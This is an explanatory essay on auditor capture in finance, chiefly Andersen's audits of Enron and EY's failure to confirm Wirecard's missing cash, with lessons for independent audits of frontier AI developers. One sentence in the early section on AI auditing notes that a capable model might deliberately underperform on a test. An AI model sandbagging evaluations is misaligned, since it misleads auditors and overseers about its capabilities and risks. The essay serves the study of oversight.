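# Auditor capture in finance and what it implies for third-party auditors of AI models

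## What is auditor capture, and why do people rely on paid auditors at all?

An auditor is an outside party that examines a company's claims and reports on whether other people can rely on them. Auditor capture occurs when the auditor serves the company's interests instead of those of the people who read the report. Capture can result from money, the hope of a job at the company, long habit, or a bias the auditor never notices.

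The best-known failures come from finance. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an American energy trader, for years before Enron went bankrupt in 2001. EY, another large accounting firm, approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard, which collapsed in 2020 after it emerged that €1.9 billion of its cash was missing. Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, gave top grades to American mortgage securities that began to fail in 2007. In each case, the party being examined had chosen and paid the examiner. This gives reason to suspect capture, but examiners can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to who pays them, and distinguishing these reasons requires some definitions.

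### Why outsiders need an intermediary

A company's managers can see its bank balances, contracts and unpaid bills, but investors see only a summary that the managers wrote. Investors can't check the summary, and they have reason to doubt it, since a flattering one tends to raise the share price and often the managers' own pay. Publishing all the records would reveal the company's contracts and customer lists to competitors, and few shareholders could make sense of them. The company instead opens its records to an auditor, an expert who promises to keep them confidential and publishes only a conclusion.

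US law requires companies that sell shares to the public to file accounts that an independent accountant has examined. This makes auditors "gatekeepers" of the market, a term used in *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, adopted in 2000. The SEC reasoned that investors who doubt the auditor will take little comfort from the audit and will be less willing to buy the shares. A believable audit therefore also helps companies raise money. This means an honest company has reason to want a strict auditor, but a dishonest one wants a lenient auditor whom investors believe to be strict.

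*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) makes a similar case for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. It argues that much of the information relevant to safety is confidential for good reasons and takes an expert to interpret. For example, developers already withhold some details of how a model might help someone build a biological weapon, because publishing them could help that person. Testing the public product also has limits. A developer may keep its most dangerous systems for internal use or give selected customers a version with fewer guardrails, and a capable model might deliberately underperform on a test.

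Outsiders have still found many problems without special access. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) credits journalists, academics and others with exposing biased algorithms in hiring, tenant screening and criminal justice. The makers then withdrew or redesigned some of them. But those investigators could study systems already in use, whereas outsiders can't study a developer's internal security practices or unreleased models in the same way.

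### Who hires the examiner

Accountants describe an audit as a relationship between three parties. *Three-party relationship*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), calls them the "responsible party", which answers for the information; the "practitioner", who examines it; and the "users", who rely on the result. For a listed company, these are the management, the audit firm and the investors. ICAEW says elsewhere that work counts as assurance only if at least one intended user is someone other than the responsible party, so a report that managers commission purely for their own use is advice.

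Either side can do the hiring in this scheme, or both can, according to ICAEW. A person buying a house, for example, hires the surveyor, so the user pays. Company auditors, by contrast, are "hired, paid, and even fired by the organizations that they audit", according to *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* in MIT Sloan Management Review. This is the client-pays model. For credit ratings, the usual term is issuer-pays, because the bond's issuer pays the fee.

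Companies pay their own auditors for practical reasons. The users of an audit are numerous and scattered, some have not bought their shares yet, and each would prefer that somebody else pay. The company is easy to identify and has to open its books anyway. A government could pay instead, but by the SEC's account, Congress chose to tolerate some conflict of interest when it wrote the securities laws rather than replace private auditors with government-paid ones. Several critics of the 2000 rule argued that by accepting client payment, Congress had implicitly condoned conflicts of that type. The SEC replied that if every conflict were acceptable, Congress would have had no reason to require auditors to be independent.

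Charging the users would not remove the problem either. Some rating agencies sell subscriptions to investors, and the SEC's *The ABCs of Credit Ratings* warns that investors may want a rating to be high or low depending on what they hold.

It is hard to tell from the label "third-party audit" who paid for the audit. In the convention Raji and colleagues set out, a company that checks its own products performs a first-party audit. A customer who checks them under a contract, or hires someone to do so, performs a second-party audit. In a third-party audit, an "ostensibly" independent body does the checking, but the company may well have hired it. Raji and colleagues note that some people would therefore refuse to call such an audit external.

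### What each verdict means

In a financial audit, the auditor compares a company's financial statements for a past period with a published accounting framework. In the United States, *AS 1000* (2024) sets out the auditor's duties. It is a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes the rules for auditors of listed companies and inspects their work. Management is responsible for the statements, and the auditor for an opinion on them. Companies want an "unqualified" opinion, which means that the statements as a whole present the company's finances fairly in all material respects. A misstatement is material if it is large or important enough to change a sensible investor's decision. Before giving an unqualified opinion, the auditor must have reasonable assurance, which is a high but not absolute level of confidence.

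A company with a clean opinion may therefore still be badly run, and its shares may be a poor buy. Many people nonetheless take the opinion as a guarantee that there is no fraud, and Brundage and colleagues count this "expectations gap" among finance's persistent problems. An auditor can cite this gap as an excuse after a scandal, but it is only a partial excuse, because the duty to seek reasonable assurance covers misstatement through fraud as well as error. The SEC's accounting staff repeated this point in *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*.

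S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) defines credit ratings as "opinions about credit risk", meaning views on whether a company or government will be able and willing to pay its debts in full and on time. Ratings typically run from AAA down to D, for default, and mostly rank borrowers against one another. Agencies share no common standard, so each applies its own method, and US law bars the SEC from regulating either the methods or the substance of the ratings. There is no agreed way to measure their accuracy, and even AAA debt sometimes defaults. An agency can therefore defend almost any single rating that turns out badly, and a critic who wants to show that its ratings were too generous has to compare a long series of them with the defaults that followed. By contrast, a single false cash balance in a company's accounts can be proved wrong by checking whether the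 money was in the bank on the date of the accounts.

Brundage and colleagues define an AI audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and judging its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors do both with deep access to non-public information. The relevant risks are misuse (for cyberattacks, say), unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The standards are less developed than accounting rules, and consist of new regulations, industry practice, and the developer's own policies. If an auditor judges a developer only against its own policies, a developer that promises little can pass easily. Brundage and colleagues found that the policies of companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic cover information security fully but the other kinds of risk only in part.

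The value of an auditor's verdict depends on how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe this. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, while at the highest the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026 they judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible and placed the best existing work at level 1, with the evaluation group METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the earliest examples. A financial auditor, by contrast, must already give investors a high degree of assurance against fraud. AI verdicts also become outdated faster, because a developer can alter a model within days of the audit, whereas a set of accounts describes a year that is already over.

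### Four causes of a wrong verdict

An auditor may approve a false claim for several reasons. The most obvious is corruption, where the auditor knows or strongly suspects that the claim is false and approves it for gain. Unconscious bias is harder to see, because the auditor sincerely believes the verdict but a stake in the client biases how they interpret the evidence. An incompetent auditor doesn't have this bias but lacks the skill, staff or method to find the problem. The client may also deceive a competent, impartial auditor, for instance with forged documents.

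Claims of unconscious bias especially need evidence, because they are easy to make and the accused will sincerely deny them. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) ran experiments on people with a tie to one interested side. The tie swayed participants' judgments even when they had clear incentives to be objective, and their private judgments matched their public ones. If they had knowingly shaded the truth to please their side, their private judgments would probably have been closer to the middle, so the experimenters concluded that participants believed their own biased assessments.

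How far this applies to working auditors is open to dispute. Academics presented research of this kind at the SEC's hearings in 2000, and Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, spoke there of "insidious" influences that auditors might not have "consciously realized". Other academics answered that auditors also have reason to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. The SEC accepted this but pointed out that audits still fail. Those failures do not show that bias was the cause.

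Incompetence can produce a bad audit even when no client is paying the auditor. For years the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government laboratory, regularly tested facial recognition products without measuring how they performed on different demographic groups, so it missed that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Raji and colleagues attribute the failure to limited capacity for auditing, and nothing in their account suggests that the vendors had bought the laboratory's favour.

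A client's deception does not always excuse the auditor who misses it. The PCAOB requires auditors to assume neither that management is honest nor that it is dishonest, and not to accept evidence that is less than persuasive. An auditor who follows these rules may still be fooled by a good forgery, but missing a
 poor one, or one that a phone call to the bank would have exposed, is harder to excuse.

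Capture in the strict sense covers corruption and unconscious bias, but these can mix with other causes of audit failure. An auditor on friendly terms with a client asks fewer questions, so a forged document gets through. A firm that cares mainly about keeping the client may staff the audit with juniors who do not know what to ask. Classifying a case therefore requires finding out what the auditor knew, what evidence was available, and whether a competent auditor with no ties to the client would have obtained it. Ratings can also fail through bad luck, since even a reasonable forecast can turn out wrong. The cause matters because the remedies differ. Prison sentences may deter a corrupt auditor, but they will have much less effect on one who sincerely believes the accounts are fine. Enron, Wirecard and the mortgage ratings each need to be classified this way, and they do not all belong in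 the same category.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

The usual safeguard against capture is independence, meaning freedom from ties that could bias the auditor's judgment. The SEC and the PCAOB both require auditors to be independent in fact and in appearance. Independence in fact means the auditor's state of mind is unbiased, and independence in appearance means a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant circumstances would believe it is.

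The appearance of independence matters because even a correct audit is of no use to investors if nobody believes it. The US Supreme Court wrote of financial statements, in a passage that the SEC quotes, that "the public must also perceive them as being accurate." Regulators also rely largely on appearance because they cannot inspect an auditor's state of mind. They write rules about things they can see, such as an auditor's shares in the client, a spouse's job there, or other services that the audit firm sells to it. An auditor can follow all of these rules and still favor the client. The audit fee is the largest visible tie to the client, but it does not disqualify an auditor.

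Governments are now extending this system to AI. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo a yearly outside audit from 2028. This is the first such requirement in any US state, according to the law firm Skadden's briefing *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The trade publication CIO Dive reported that California has since passed laws on private bodies that assess AI systems and on a state registry of AI auditors. The Illinois act bars payment that depends on the audit's result, but it lets the developer choose its auditor and pay the fee, as Enron did with Andersen and Wirecard with EY.

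## How did Arthur Andersen come to approve Enron's accounts?

Enron began as a gas pipeline company in Houston and grew in the 1990s into one of the world's largest energy traders. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was then one of the five biggest accounting firms. On 8 November 2001 Enron announced that it would restate its accounts back to 1997, and on 2 December it filed for bankruptcy. Enron's managers hid some facts from Andersen, but Andersen knew many others and approved the accounts anyway.

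Most of the evidence comes from two investigations. In *Report of Investigation*, Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), all Enron directors, examined the company's dealings with partnerships that its own executives ran. Winokur took no part in judging the board because he had sat on it when it approved some of those dealings. The directors' lawyers interviewed more than 65 people, but the directors reported that Andersen would not let its staff speak to them. Batson (2003), in *Final Report of Neal Batson, Court-Appointed Examiner*, drew on sworn statements from Andersen accountants. As examiner in the bankruptcy case, Batson decided only whether there was enough evidence to put a claim before a jury, not who was liable.

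### How Chewco kept debt off the balance sheet

Enron was investing heavily in projects that would take years to earn anything. More borrowing would have threatened the credit ratings that its trading business depended on, and issuing new shares would have reduced its earnings per share. Enron therefore put many investments into separate entities whose debts did not appear on its balance sheet. Many of these were special-purpose entities (SPEs), companies or partnerships with one narrow purpose, such as owning an asset.

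Accounting rules normally required a company to consolidate any special-purpose entity (SPE) it sponsored, meaning to add the SPE's assets and debts to its own. The company could avoid this only if an independent owner controlled the SPE, invested equity worth at least 3% of the SPE's capital, and kept that equity at risk throughout.

Enron created Chewco, an SPE, to keep the debt of an older partnership, JEDI, off its balance sheet. Enron had formed JEDI in 1993 with CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. Enron contributed $250 million of its own shares and CalPERS $250 million in cash. Because the two controlled JEDI jointly, Enron could leave JEDI's debt off its balance sheet. In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to invest in a bigger partnership, and agreed to buy CalPERS's share of JEDI for $383 million. Enron would then have to consolidate JEDI unless a new independent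 partner replaced CalPERS.

Chewco became that partner in November 1997. Michael Kopper, who worked for Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran it. Chewco needed about $11.5 million of outside equity to satisfy the 3% rule, but Enron looked for investors and found none. By the end of December it had arranged this instead:

- Barclays Bank lent Chewco $240 million, which Enron guaranteed.
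- JEDI itself advanced Chewco $132 million.
- Another $11.5 million counted as equity. Kopper put in about $125,000, and Barclays supplied the other $11.4 million through two shell companies.

The $11.4 million was effectively a loan. The paperwork used the word "yield" where a loan agreement would use "interest", so that Barclays could record a loan while Enron recorded equity. According to Powers and colleagues, this was common practice at the time. But Barclays also demanded $6.6 million in cash as security, which JEDI paid from the proceeds of an asset it had just sold. Barclays could recover that amount from the deposit, so it was not at risk, and at most $4.9 million of the equity could count, or about 1.3% of Chewco's capital. Chewco therefore failed the test from the start, and because JEDI's treatment depended on Chewco's, Enron should have consolidated both.

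Enron and Andersen reached that conclusion only in the autumn of 2001. The correction changed four years of accounts, as these figures from Powers and colleagues show (in millions of dollars):

| Year | Net income Enron had reported | Reduction from consolidating Chewco and JEDI | Debt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 105 | 28 | 711 |
| 1998 | 703 | 133 | 561 |
| 1999 | 893 | 153 | 685 |
| 2000 | 979 | 91 | 628 |

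### What Andersen knew

Andersen reviewed Chewco in 1997 and billed Enron $80,000. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, told Congress in December 2001 that the firm knew a large bank had supplied the $11.4 million and judged that the money met the 3% test. He said it had not known about the cash deposit. But Andersen's working papers record the payment from JEDI to Chewco that funded the deposit, and its staff had traced the cash to JEDI's records. Powers and colleagues could not establish whether the staff saw, or should have seen, where the money went next.

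Batson found that Enron's officers often concealed important facts about SPE deals from Andersen. Some had secretly promised outside investors their money back, and Andersen accountants said they would not have approved the accounting had they known. Batson accepted that this was deception, but said a jury could still find that the risk was obvious and that Andersen had overlooked it and should have planned its audits to detect such deception.

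Deception does not explain all of Andersen's errors. In 1999 Andersen approved a deal with LJM1, a partnership that Fastow ran, and later admitted it had been wrong to think the deal met the 3% rule. Accountancy Age's *Andersen in second Enron probe* (2001) reported that Andersen's head of audit, C. E. Andrews, told a Senate committee this was a professional judgment "that turned out to be wrong". Taken alone, this error would be a case of incompetence.

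The LJM1 deal was also the first of several supposed hedges. A hedge normally works like insurance: an outside party agrees, for a fee, to cover losses on an investment. In Enron's version, the SPE that promised to cover the losses held mainly Enron's own shares. If the investments and Enron's share price fell together, the SPE would be unable to pay, and this happened in late 2000 and early 2001. Until then, the arrangement made Enron's earnings look much better than they were. In the second half of 2000, a group of these SPEs named the Raptors accounted for $532 million of Enron's $650 million in pre-tax earnings.

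Andersen knew that Enron's shares backed the Raptors, because it was paid more than $1 million to advise on their structure and accounting. Enron apparently hid one important term from Andersen. A second Fastow partnership, LJM2, had invested $30 million in the first Raptor as its outside owner, and was to receive $41 million before that Raptor hedged anything. Even without knowing this, Andersen could see that Enron was insuring itself with its own stock.

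The loans that Batson calls prepay transactions are stronger evidence against Andersen, because the auditors saw the problem and gave way. Enron received cash up front in deals that looked like commodity trades but were in substance loans, and it reported the cash as coming from its operations. These deals supplied all of its $1.2 billion in operating cash flow in 1999 and $1.5 billion of the $4.8 billion in 2000. In both years, Andersen suggested that Enron disclose their effect. Enron's managers refused, although another Andersen client, Aquila, had published a disclosure of this kind. Andersen decided that the accounts were not materially misleading without one.

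Andersen rejected much of this criticism. In its reply to Powers and colleagues, Andersen (2002) accused Enron of shifting the blame and argued that Enron collapsed because its executives and board made bad business decisions. Enron's managers did devise the partnerships, but Andersen still had to judge whether the resulting accounts were fair.

### What the account was worth

Enron told its shareholders that it paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work in 2000. Batson put the 2000 total slightly lower, at $47.9 million, up from $26.5 million in 1998. He found that most of the fees were for auditing and for advice on designing SPE deals and accounting for them. According to Powers and colleagues, Enron paid $5.7 million for work on Chewco and the LJM partnerships, on top of the regular audit fees. Andersen was therefore auditing deals that it had been paid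 to help design. After Enron, Congress banned auditors from selling many kinds of non-audit services to the companies they audit.

Berardino argued that the fees were too small to have influenced the firm. In an interview that CFO quoted, he responded to a suggestion that Enron might be worth $100 million a year by calling it "a fraction of 1 percent of our fees" at a $10 billion organisation. The $52 million in fees that Enron reported for 2000 was about half of 1% of that $10 billion. Protecting Enron would have made no sense if Andersen had been weighing its worldwide reputation against one client's fees.

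That calculation treats the firm as a single decision-maker, but partners with their own careers at stake made most of the decisions. In October 1999 a senior colleague congratulated the Enron team on fees of $47 million and growth of 88%, which had made Enron Andersen's largest client "by a wide margin". The Houston office ran the account, so losing Enron would have hurt Houston far more than the firm as a whole. It would have hurt David Duncan, the partner in charge of the account, the most, because his position in the firm rested on this client. Fees too small to sway Berardino could therefore have swayed Duncan, though this shows only that Duncan had a motive.

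Andersen's staff also had reason to see Enron as a possible future employer. Between 1989 and 2000, at least 86 Andersen accountants went to work there, and some became key executives in its accounting and treasury departments. An auditor who challenged Enron's figures might be challenging a former colleague or a company they hoped to join.

### Objections inside the firm

Andersen's staff raised many of the problems years before Enron collapsed. In the audit of Enron's 1997 accounts, the team proposed corrections totalling about $51 million. Enron declined to make them, but Andersen judged the amount immaterial and signed the accounts anyway. The corrections came to nearly half of the $105 million in net income that Enron reported that year.

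Berardino defended this decision before Congress. He said that unusual charges had depressed Enron's 1997 profit, and that the corrections came to less than 8% of what the company earned in a normal year. Auditors do sometimes measure errors against a normal year's profit, because otherwise even a trivial error would look material in a year when a company barely broke even. An auditor with no stake in Enron might have made the same choice, but it also avoided a confrontation with a valuable client.

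In May 1999 Benjamin Neuhausen, a senior Andersen accountant, wrote to Duncan about the plan for Enron's chief financial officer to run LJM1. He saw "conflicts of interest galore" and asked why any director in their right mind would approve it. Enron's board approved it the following month. In February 2000 John Stewart, another senior partner, wrote that he believed the special-purpose entity in the structure that became the Raptors had no substance. Batson found no evidence that Andersen ever told Enron's board how serious its internal concerns were.

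Carl Bass, the most persistent critic, worked in the Professional Standards Group, which advised Andersen's audit teams on difficult accounting questions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*, he objected to several of Enron's off-the-books entities, including the Raptors. He also questioned a $50 million gain that Enron wanted to report on a video venture with the rental chain Blockbuster. Enron's executives complained about him. An Andersen executive's handwritten notes, quoted in Fox News' *Andersen whistleblower was removed*, include the line "Client sees need to replace Carl". Andersen took him off the account in 2001.

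Bass's removal is the clearest sign of capture in the case. His job was to check the audit team's judgment, and Andersen removed him after Enron complained. But the Texas accountancy board later revoked the licences of Bass and his colleague Thomas Bauer after finding that their audits of Enron had violated professional standards. Both were still fighting the decision in 2011, according to the Associated Press' *Accountants, Texas Board Still at Odds Over Enron*.

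On 6 February 2001 Andersen's managers met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, and decided to do so. They thought fees could reach $100 million a year and that Andersen could manage the risks, according to a document described by Fox News (2015). A participant's email to Duncan and Bauer records "significant" discussion of the LJM deals and of how much they mattered to Enron's reported income. It also includes a suggestion to ask Enron's board to set up a special committee to judge whether the deals were fair to Enron.

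Six days later Duncan's team met the audit committee, the directors responsible for overseeing Enron's accounts. At the internal meeting, a slide had described Enron's deals as often requiring "extreme" judgment in applying accounting rules. The version for the directors used "significant" instead. Andersen had also calculated how much of Enron's income came from its riskiest accounting, but did not share the figures. It told the directors that it had reviewed the required disclosures on the partnerships and would issue an unqualified opinion. Several directors later testified that Andersen had never told them how large the high-risk deals were.

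Notes related to the meeting suggest that Duncan may have said "extreme" aloud, so the change to the slide doesn't prove that he hid his view. The record of the February meeting also doesn't show that anyone there believed the accounts were false. They saw a risk, thought they could manage it, and stood to earn a great deal if they were right, which is consistent with unconscious bias. Corruption remains possible, and Batson concluded that a jury could find that Andersen had knowingly helped Enron's officers to mislead investors. But he also suggested that the main explanation might be that Andersen had "simply lost sight of its duties".

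### Andersen's collapse

Andersen did resist Enron near the end. In September 2001 it made Enron reverse part of its accounting for the Raptors, which led to a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity. Enron revealed the reduction on 16 October, along with a $544 million charge against earnings. The day before, Duncan had warned Enron that its news release "could be misconstrued or misunderstood by investors", according to a memo described in the Los Angeles Times' *Andersen Memo Cites Objections*.

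By then Andersen's staff had begun to discard documents. On 12 October, one of the firm's lawyers had sent a reminder of its policy on keeping and destroying documents. Fox News, citing congressional sources, reported that Duncan told investigators this reminder started the destruction. The shredding continued after the SEC began asking Enron questions, and stopped only when the SEC subpoenaed Andersen in November. Andersen fired Duncan in January 2002, saying he had acted against orders. Enron dismissed Andersen the same week.

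In March 2002 the Justice Department indicted the entire firm, which had about 85,000 staff worldwide, for obstruction of justice. According to a document in the archive of the SEC Historical Society (2002), prosecutors alleged "wholesale destruction" of Enron papers in Houston and instructions to destroy more in Portland, Chicago and London. Large clients such as Delta Air Lines and Merck had already begun to leave, and hundreds more followed. A jury convicted Andersen in June. By the end of August, within a year of Enron's first announcement, the firm had collapsed and stopped auditing listed companies.

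The trial was about the documents, so the jury did not have to decide whether the audits were sound. In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*. The law made it a crime to "corruptly" persuade others to withhold documents from an official proceeding. The trial judge had told jurors they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful. The justices held that prosecutors had to prove the firm knew it was doing wrong and had a particular proceeding in mind.

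The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), which had supported Andersen's appeal, argues in *Arthur Andersen, LLP v. United States* that the conviction depended on one in-house lawyer's edits to a single memo, the one Duncan wrote about the news release. The lawyer had suggested removing words that implied Andersen thought the release was misleading. The ruling came too late to revive the firm, as Hasnas notes in *The Significant Meaninglessness of Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*. The ruling did not vindicate the audits, and the old conviction is not evidence that they were corrupt.

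### Was Andersen laxer than its rivals?

*Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (Eisenberg and Macey, 2004) found no evidence that Andersen's clients restated, or corrected, their published accounts at a significantly different rate from the clients of other large audit firms. The paper tested the view, common after Enron, that Andersen had been an unusually bad auditor. If Andersen had been more lenient than other large firms, more of its clients should have had to restate. The study covered about 1,000 large public companies between 1997 and 2001, and allowed for differences in size, region, industry and year.

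Restatements are an imperfect measure of audit quality. A company corrects an error only after someone discovers it, so an auditor who helps clients hide errors may look good for years. A simple count also gives Enron's restatement the same weight as a minor correction elsewhere. And because restatements are rare, a sample of this size could miss a modest difference between firms. Even so, if Andersen had been lax with its clients in general, the comparison would have had a fair chance of showing it.

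The result weakens any explanation that depends on a uniquely corrupt culture at Andersen, but it weakens the case for capture much less. Clients also chose and paid the other large firms, which sold them consulting too. If that arrangement biased auditors at all the firms, a comparison among them would show no difference. Capture could also be confined to an office or a partner with one dominant client, and a firm-wide average would then hide it. Bass's removal and the fees at stake in Houston fit this second possibility, but a single case cannot show how common such capture was.

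Later evidence also counts against the idea that Andersen's people were simply bad auditors. BYU Marriott's *BYU Study* describes research into whether watching their firm implode changed how former Andersen employees worked. The researchers compared recent audits by 199 of them, now partners at the four remaining large firms, with audits by 1,446 of their peers. The former Andersen staff appeared to do better, and only 0.8% of their clients later had to correct mistakes that the audit had missed. The experience may have made them more careful, but rival firms also chose to hire and promote them, so they may have been better than the average Andersen auditor all along.

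## Why did EY not find that Wirecard's €1.9 billion was missing?

Wirecard, based near Munich, processed card payments for shops and websites. In 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, and its value peaked at €24 billion. On 18 June 2020 it disclosed that EY could not find enough evidence for €1.9 billion of its cash. That was about a quarter of its balance sheet, according to the AfD's *Sondervotum Wirecard* (2023), an opposition party's dissenting opinion in the parliamentary inquiry. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week after the disclosure. EY had given Wirecard's accounts unqualified opinions for about a decade.

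Andersen had to judge difficult accounting questions about deals that Enron had really made. EY had the easier task of checking whether Wirecard's money was in the bank, but it did not ask the bank in its audits for 2016, 2017 and 2018.

### Where the cash was supposed to be

Wirecard said it worked through outside companies in parts of Asia, and it called this business third-party acquiring. On paper, the business produced half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its profit. Most of this business supposedly came from three partners in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines.

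KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) explains how the arrangement worked on paper. Wirecard referred merchants to a partner, which processed their card payments. Wirecard recorded the merchants' entire fees as revenue and the partner's commission as a cost, and the partner owed it the difference. But Wirecard had also promised to cover the partner's losses, for example when cardholders reversed their payments. As security for this promise, most of the money owed to Wirecard went to a trustee, who was supposed to hold it for Wirecard in accounts at OCBC, a bank in Singapore.

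Wirecard reported these balances as its own cash. KPMG doubted that they qualified as cash, because Wirecard would have had to put up other security before withdrawing much of the money, but it accepted that the accounting rules left room for interpretation. KPMG could trace only €85 million that the partners had paid into accounts at Wirecard's own bank between 2016 and 2018. Another €1 billion or so had supposedly gone to the trustee.

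This arrangement would suit a company that was inventing profits. Invented customers never pay, so their unpaid bills pile up until somebody asks about them. With a trustee, Wirecard could record the bills as paid without any money reaching the accounts it used for daily business.

### The missing bank confirmation

An auditor normally checks a bank balance by writing directly to the bank, using contact details found independently, and the bank replies directly to the auditor. The client may have to authorise the reply but should not handle it, because the client could then forge it. According to PYMNTS, a senior auditor at another firm told the Financial Times that this is the first thing students learn at audit school. When a trustee holds the money, the trustee can confirm the arrangement, but only the bank can independently confirm the balance.

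For 2016 to 2018, EY relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard itself, according to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. Alexander Geschonneck, who led KPMG's investigation, told German MPs that there were no bank documents at all for those years. In testimony reported by the NZ Herald, he said that KPMG's own checks were "not rocket science".

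The trustee's letters were especially weak evidence because Wirecard's accountants had used them to write the books. Every quarter the trustee confirmed a total, without listing any payments, and Wirecard adjusted its records to match. KPMG found that the books and the letters agreed, but they would have agreed whether or not the money existed.

EY has cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws in its defence. Those laws might explain why a bank would refuse to discuss a trustee's account without his permission, but EY could have asked the trustee for permission and declined to give a clean opinion if he refused. A source told the Financial Times that the trustee had no escrow account at OCBC. If that is right, an honest reply from the bank would have exposed the problem.

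In March 2016, the trustee nearly revealed the truth about the accounts to EY because people in Singapore, Dubai and Munich had failed to coordinate their stories, according to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023). Wirecard's managers rushed to explain his statement, and he then assured EY that he did hold the cash. The contradiction was a strong reason to check with the bank, but EY accepted the trustee's second answer.

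The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, set up an inquiry after Wirecard's collapse and appointed Martin Wambach, a partner at the audit firm Rödl & Partner, to examine EY's work. His team searched 90 gigabytes of EY's data, including 40,000 emails. According to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*, Wambach found serious shortcomings in the audits for 2014 to 2016. EY had missed signs of fraud risk, had not fully followed professional guidelines, and had relied on executives' verbal assurances on key questions.

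Wambach also examined the 2018 audit, in which EY had checked the Asian revenue only indirectly, through confirmations from the partners and the trustee. These confirmations contained inconsistencies that could have alerted EY. It had not fully checked the payment systems of two partners, Senjo and Al Alam. Without data on individual transactions, EY could not confirm that merchants had made the sales on which Wirecard claimed its fees.

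### How EY and BaFin responded to the warnings

EY had more reason than most auditors to be suspicious. In April 2015 the Financial Times began a series of articles, "House of Wirecard", about oddities in the company's accounts. That October J Capital Research, a firm that looks for overvalued companies, recommended short-selling the shares, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. Short-sellers profit if others believe their criticism, which is a reason to check it but not to ignore it.

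In 2016 an EY employee told the firm that Wirecard managers might have committed fraud in India and that one of them had tried to bribe an auditor. An investigation called "Ring" followed. KPMG's *Informationsband zur unabhängigen Sonderuntersuchung bei der Wirecard AG* (2020) lists its subjects as a conflict of interest, inflated earnings at an Indian business and attempted bribery. EY nevertheless kept approving Wirecard's accounts.

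In January 2019 the Financial Times reported that Wirecard staff in Singapore had backdated contracts and inflated revenue. EY did extra checks on Singapore during its 2018 audit. A parliamentary question in the Bundestag cites a Berliner Zeitung report that EY also warned APAS, Germany's audit regulator, on 13 February 2019 about suspected irregularities in Wirecard's 2018 accounts. EY still approved those accounts without asking OCBC about the cash.

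BaFin, the financial regulator, acted against Wirecard's critics. In February 2019 it temporarily banned new short sales of Wirecard shares, and in April it filed a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists. The Independent noted that the ban made Wirecard's claim to be the victim of market manipulation more credible. The ban may also have made it easier for EY to discount the criticism, though BaFin had not audited the cash and its ban was not evidence that the accounts were correct.

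Later articles concerned the Asian business directly. In April 2019 the Financial Times reported that three partners had supplied 95% of Wirecard's 2016 earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. In October it published internal documents naming 34 supposed customers of one partner. Eight had closed by the dates the documents gave for their payments, and 15 said they had never heard of the partner. Wirecard replied that the names were labels for groups of real merchants. In December the newspaper asked about the money in the trustee accounts.

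### What KPMG could and could not verify

Wirecard's supervisory board, which oversaw its managers, hired KPMG in October 2019 to investigate the allegations. Wirecard delivered some documents months late, repeatedly postponed interviews and said its management board kept no minutes. It could not supply the real names of the customers behind the 34 labels for 2016 to 2018, so KPMG could not check whether those customers existed.

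KPMG also could not verify the cash. The trustee had resigned in late 2019 and no longer answered Wirecard's questions, so KPMG could not get the old bank statements. Wirecard said a new trustee, a law firm, had moved the money to two banks in the Philippines. The statements for the new accounts showed opening deposits of €1,000 in December 2019 and then, on 16 December, a much larger payment into each account. They did not mention Wirecard, and KPMG could not connect the money to any payment from the partners.

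KPMG concluded in April 2020 that it could not determine whether the Asian revenue for 2016 to 2018 existed. In *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020), Wirecard told investors that the inquiry had found no incriminating evidence of false accounts. This was misleading, because KPMG had not seen the records that would have settled the question.

KPMG also received false reassurance. On 4 March 2020 an employee at a branch of one Philippine bank told KPMG's investigators that the money there belonged to Wirecard. Wirecard also supplied more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019, which matched the partners' statements to within 0.017%. KPMG reported no significant doubts about the data at that stage. Wirecard's insolvency administrator later concluded that the Asian business had probably never existed. If so, a specialist team looking for fraud had checked one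 set of invented figures against another.

KPMG did not accept the employee's word as proof of the balance. It wanted a direct reply from the department at each bank that handled such inquiries, but the coronavirus pandemic delayed this. By then, EY had received what looked like confirmations from both banks. According to Ciferi, the banks told EY in June that the account statements were fabricated. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts, and on 22 June Wirecard said that the money probably did not exist.

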